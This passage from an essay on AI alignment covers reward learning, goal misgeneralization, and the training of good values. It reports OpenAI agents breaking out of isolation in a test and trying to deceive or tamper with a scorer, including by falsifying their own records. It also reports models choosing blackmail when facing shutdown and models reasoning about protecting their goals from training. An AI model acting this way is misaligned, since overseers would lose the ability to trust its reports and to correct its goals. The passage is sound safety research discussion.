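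An agent with foresight might also prevent the shift. Byrnes notes that people sometimes avoid an addictive drug because of what it would do to them, and an agent that wanted people to press its button might avoid the wire for the same reason. Cohen's agent would touch the wire as an experiment because it wants reward and is unsure where reward comes from, but an agent that only wants the button pressed has no such reason to touch it.

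One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that even the desire for the button would last, since people with addictions often want to be free of them. Byrnes replied that people want this because they have many other drives, and that the designers in his scenario would already have switched off such drives in the AI. His reply depends on the designers having found all of those drives.

The agent's interest in the button also depends on continued reward, like a sign-tracking rat's interest in a lever. If the agent lost interest after repeated presses without reward, it would not have cared about the button in the lasting sense, though it could still do a lot of harm before then.

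### Agents that studied their scorer

Language models can learn about tests and graders from text before anyone rewards them for passing a test. Many also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence of why they cheat. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this reasoning to catalogue cheating in its own tests. In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR concluded that the systems knew users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. The systems had therefore not simply misunderstood the task, though this does not show that they valued a high score for its own sake.

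In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI initially said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents' main motive seemed instead to be learning how the test was scored.

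In the test, each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness and was told that it would fail if it used any other method. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, though they had not meant to set impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

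Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would examine their records to see how they got the answer. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, including falsifying records of their own actions. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

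This mistaken belief made getting the answers and getting the score separate goals. If the agents had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped on the first evening. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists other reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining access to useful equipment.

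The agents focused more on the automated scorer than on people. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When investigators found agents reasoning about falsifying their records, the falsified records were always meant for the scorer. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with access to all their records could have read it. METR does not know why, but suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid basing rewards on it.

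### Care, means or habit

Such behaviour could come from a lasting concern for scores, but there are at least two other explanations. The agent might want to complete its task and treat the scorer as an obstacle to getting its work accepted. Or training might have given it a habit of investigating how a task is checked whenever it gets stuck, which it continues whether or not the score matters.

The July incident is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that the agents were trying to complete their tasks. Many had concluded that their task was impossible by the permitted method, so deceiving the scorer could not help them do what the test asked. They may still have wanted to be counted as successful, perhaps because they had a lasting concern for scores, or because they took that goal from the instructions and would have dropped it when the test ended.

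Some agents also risked their own scores by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their attempts but give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse. However, some of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have, and a recruiter argued that they therefore had no score left to lose. Others may have cared about the group's success or been doing what other agents asked. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

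The evidence for habit is equally indirect. Some agents altered records even though they had already realised that a scorer would probably not use them. This could be a habit that persisted after it stopped being useful, but at least one agent reasoned that the attempt might help a little, which would make it a low-effort gamble rather than a habit.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give copies of the same model an impossible task under two conditions. In the first, they would promise full marks for an honest report that the task is impossible. An agent that cared about its score should then give the report, while an agent with a habit of investigating scorers might still investigate this one. In the second, the agent would attempt the same task for an ordinary user and get no score unless it switched on a grading program. An agent that wanted the task done would have no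 reason to switch it on, but an agent that cared about scores would. The researchers would have to repeat both versions in many settings to find out whether the motive lasted beyond one kind of test.

METR could not run experiments like these on the main model involved, an internal model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either. The investigators worked from messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could therefore establish what the agents wrote about the scorer, but not whether reward had taught the agents to care about it.

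## Whether early training can fix the right target

An agent that keeps learning from reward will encounter more and more cases where its reward differs from its designers' aims. One response is to teach it the right goal early and then stop changing its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that both stopping and continuing can go badly wrong, and he offers no solution.

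### When to stop updating desires

Byrnes describes an agent that nobody has built yet, with two learning processes. One updates its model of the world, as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The agent needs the first process to do much of value, but designers could switch off or limit the second.

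If the designers let the reward keep shaping the agent's desires, those desires come to match the reward, including its flaws, which can lead to specification gaming. For example, an agent rewarded for positive feedback might try to get more of it by kidnapping the families of the people who give it. If the designers switch the process off, the agent keeps whatever errors its desires contained at that moment, which is how Byrnes now describes goal misgeneralization. One reader pointed out that an agent can have both problems at once, so there may be no safe point between them.

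The simplest plan is to stop all updates to desires after a set time. This works only if the agent learns the intended goal before the flawed one. In the earlier gosling detector example, "mother" was the better choice for the first 220 moments, but only because the flawed concept needed extra links. If it had needed none, there would have been no good time to stop the updates.

Byrnes expects this to happen with honesty. Suppose designers want an agent to avoid misleading people, but can punish deception only when they catch it. Avoiding deception and avoiding getting caught both require a model of what the other person believes, so the honest goal is not obviously simpler. People also show annoyance when they catch a deception, so getting caught is easier to learn about than deceiving. The agent would then have the wrong goal from the first update, and stopping training early would preserve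 that goal.

Designers could instead block only some updates. They might find the agent's concept of human flourishing, turn it into a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. John Wentworth proposed a similar plan in 2022 and Byrnes did so in 2023, though Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about it.

Imprinting shows that an animal can largely stop changing one preference while it goes on learning about everything else. A chick's preference stays stable in large part because the chick avoids strange objects. People can protect their preferences deliberately. Byrnes, for example, says he has never smoked because he does not want to become someone who craves cigarettes.

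The comparison does not help designers choose the right target. Lorenz's goslings became attached to people, and the end of the sensitive period protected that attachment as well as it protects other goslings' attachment to geese. Goslings usually follow the right animal because their mother is there when they hatch, and natural selection fitted the period to her presence over many generations. Designers would have to work out for themselves when an agent's desires were right. The protection is also incomplete, since long exposure to a second object can reverse a chick's preference. A gosling needs its preference only while it is growing up, beside a mother who changes little, whereas an agent might have to keep its goal while its knowledge and abilities changed greatly.

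### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. He expects such rewards to teach a capable agent to break rules in secret. The agent might begin with small breaches that nobody notices. Each breach gets the agent something it wants and brings no penalty, so the agent learns that undetected rule-breaking is good in general. Eventually it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering power.

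He contrasts this with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being gives him a button that harms aliens too far away to ever affect him. On the first day, one press would put a speck of dust in an alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, and he would press it. The offers then get worse, and by the tenth day a press would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

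He suggests the difference is that he finds the very thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant. His brain's reward depends partly on what he is thinking, so harming them would be immediately unpleasant even if nobody caught him. The agent in training receives no penalty for an undetected breach.

It is puzzling that this reaction should extend to aliens, whom he has never seen. Byrnes proposes a mechanism similar to his imprinting circuit:

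1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and touch.
2. When they detect a person, they train a predictor to recognise the same thing from the brain's higher-level activity.
3. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps working, so the mere thought of a person can set it off.

Learning stops permanently in the imprinting circuit, but here it pauses whenever the person is alone and resumes in company. Without these pauses, the detector would be inactive during every thought about an absent friend, and the predictor would gradually learn to treat such thoughts as unrelated to people. The pauses mean that compassion learned face to face can last through long absences and extend to imagined strangers.

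This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes says he has simplified it. One reader guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that fear of the police and dependence on other people explain much of human decency. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that such care is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is. He also does not think that every reward based on thoughts will work. Curiosity is such a reward, since it depends on what the agent fails to predict, and he expects it to make an agent less safe.

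To build such a reward, designers would need a way to detect what a machine is thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reward based on written reasoning would therefore miss much of the machine's thinking. A detector that read the network's internal activity could catch more, but it would also become part of the reward source, and training would favour any bad thoughts the detector missed. Designers might limit this by pausing the updates outside trusted situations, if they knew which situations to trust.

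### When concepts change

Even a perfectly chosen desire could go wrong later, because the concept it refers to can change. Byrnes considers this the main difficulty with fixing desires early, and calls it *concept extrapolation*. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, which shift as the agent learns more. In an unfamiliar situation, the associations may also conflict. For example, persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith is helpful in some ways and not in others.

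New technology could produce much stranger cases. Faced with one, an agent might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept with better ones that it has no desires about, and so become indifferent to people.

A person can think about a case from several angles and notice how each one feels. Byrnes argues that this makes concepts like flourishing seem more dependable than they are. When people ask whether some future counts as human flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so they answer from their own moral reactions. A machine that had only the concept would have no such reactions to draw on.

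Designers could look for a concept precise enough to have no unclear cases. Byrnes doesn't know of one that would also be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society from other AIs. Researchers disagree about how bad the resulting failures would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline or a future that is merely less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the pessimists but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

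### Machines as parents and as children

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He used a mother and her baby as an example of a more capable being guided by the needs of a less capable one. Other people hope that AI, because people created it, will care for humanity as children care for their parents.

*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the second hope. In nearly every kind of mammal and bird, parents look after their offspring, but offspring rarely look after their parents. Humans are an exception because of a history that AI doesn't share. Human children need a lot of care for many years, people live in groups, and grandparents can look after children and pass on knowledge. Under those conditions, people who cared for their parents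 also helped their own siblings and children survive.

Imprinting gives even less support to this hope than the website's argument suggests. A gosling follows its mother because she protects it, but does nothing to protect her. A machine that imprinted on people in the same way might stay close to them without caring what happened to them.

Offspring rarely care for their parents, but this doesn't count against Hinton's proposal to give machines maternal instincts, because parental care is common. Parental care is easy to misdirect, however. Nearly every ewe will accept a strange lamb in a jacket soaked in birth fluid, and gerygones judge a hatchling partly by its down feathers. A machine with maternal instincts would also need some way to recognise that people were doing well, and it might come to care about smiles or an absence of complaints instead.

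One answer to the argument from history is that engineers do not have to repeat evolution. If they understood how the human brain makes people care about others' welfare, they could build the same mechanism into a machine. Byrnes is working on this, but he writes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how that part of the brain's reward works. Without that mechanism, he expects agents trained mainly by reward to treat people with "callous indifference", however well the agents understand them. In his example, someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream or want to fit in.

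Another answer is that language models may pick up care from the human writing they learn from. The website predicts that this will fail and that an AI's preferences will be related to human ones only in strange and complicated ways. That seems too pessimistic for current models. Byrnes points out that a model trained to predict human text also produces humanlike text, and so inherits human tendencies, including kindness. He counts the apparent niceness of such models as some evidence that they really are nice. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a median human would, he would probably pick Claude's preferences. Both men remain worried about future systems.

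The website also warns that an AI that people had encouraged to love its parents might care only about things that usually accompany such love. It might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and give the last generation a modestly comfortable life while it took the rest of the universe. Hinton's proposal carries a similar risk, because good mothers often overrule their babies. Babies make their own decisions once they grow up, but a maternal machine would have to let adults make theirs from the start.

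### Choosing among concepts a model already has

A gosling has to form a concept of its mother before its innate signals can select it, as in Cannell's proxy matching. Designers of a language model have an easier task. The model learns from a vast amount of text about human welfare before any reward training begins, so reward training only has to select a concept the model already has.

However, the model has also learned from text about what people approve of, how graders award marks and how machines behave in science fiction. Many of these concepts would fit the same training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can influence which concept a model adopts. They trained models first on documents about how the developers wanted them to behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if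 the earlier documents differed. Brown and Young's maze agents also learned different things from the same goal, depending on their earlier training.

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that existing concepts could also ease the problem of extrapolation, since models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. He added that much of human morality comes from culture and argument, since for most of history people lived alongside slavery without objecting. He would rather be ruled by something with Claude's morality than by a randomly chosen human. Byrnes replied that current models are basically fine because they imitate people, but he expects reward to shape future models more and imitation less. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules.

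### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching a language model to behave well in situations unlike those in its training. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, a company is about to decommission the model, which has learned from emails that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option in 22% of cases.

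The researchers first trained copies of the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. They then tried versions in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. To produce these, they gave extra instructions to the model that wrote the examples, such as to be open and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. Third, they trained on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

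| Further training | Amount of text | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was the least like the test, but training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

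Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why good behaviour is good. Their results fit this, but the extra instructions probably changed what the AI did in the examples as well as how it explained itself. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model made bad choices 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

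Other experiments support the idea that training selects among concepts the model already has. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a machine from fiction. The researchers therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

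These improvements lasted through later training with reward. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not push the model to behave differently. A harder test would use a flawed reward and check whether the good behaviour survived. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards when training encourages this.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the most successful of many attempts, on older models, and the blackmail rate was still 19%. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference remained in Claude Opus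 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn a good character without fully adopting it as its own.

### Goals that resist correction

If a model adopts a goal, later training may fail to remove it, even if the model doesn't resist. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail, in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers. They traced these two traits largely to the model that had written the examples. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the questions did not. If traits pass from one model to the next in this way, early mistakes could last. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more generally that the behaviour developers aim for today will strongly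 influence later and more powerful models.

A more capable model might also protect its goals on purpose. Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years on a disarmament project to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is, because without his motivation the project would fail. Byrnes expects capable agents to resist changes to their goals for the same reason, though he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their values as they age. A reader replied that people may accept such changes only because they don't plan hard enough to prevent them.

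Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that a current language model already does some of the reasoning this would require. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they report that while reading records of standard tests, they noticed GLM-5.3 occasionally considering how training might reinforce its actions. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training.

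GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. If it was wrong, the same reasoning would lead it to protect goals they did not intend. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could behave well throughout training to keep training from changing those goals. They have not shown that GLM-5.3's reasoning changed the outcome of its training. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking and from reasoning about how developers test and score models. If so, reward had already been shaping the model's goals before the model began to protect them.

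Resistance to further training preserves a good goal and a bad one equally well, so its value depends on how likely the goal is to be right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of having the right goal, and further training would correct a wrong goal 60% of the time and spoil a right one 20% of the time. A model that accepts the training ends up with the right goal in (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 74% of cases. A model that resists stays at 70%, so resistance does harm even though the goal was probably right. If the training would instead spoil a right goal 30% of the time, accepting it gives only 67%, and resistance helps.

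These numbers are invented. Before developers could reasonably want a model to resist them, they would need good estimates of the real numbers. The chance that the model's goal is already right may be the hardest to estimate, because a model protecting a bad goal would have a reason to behave well whenever developers checked.
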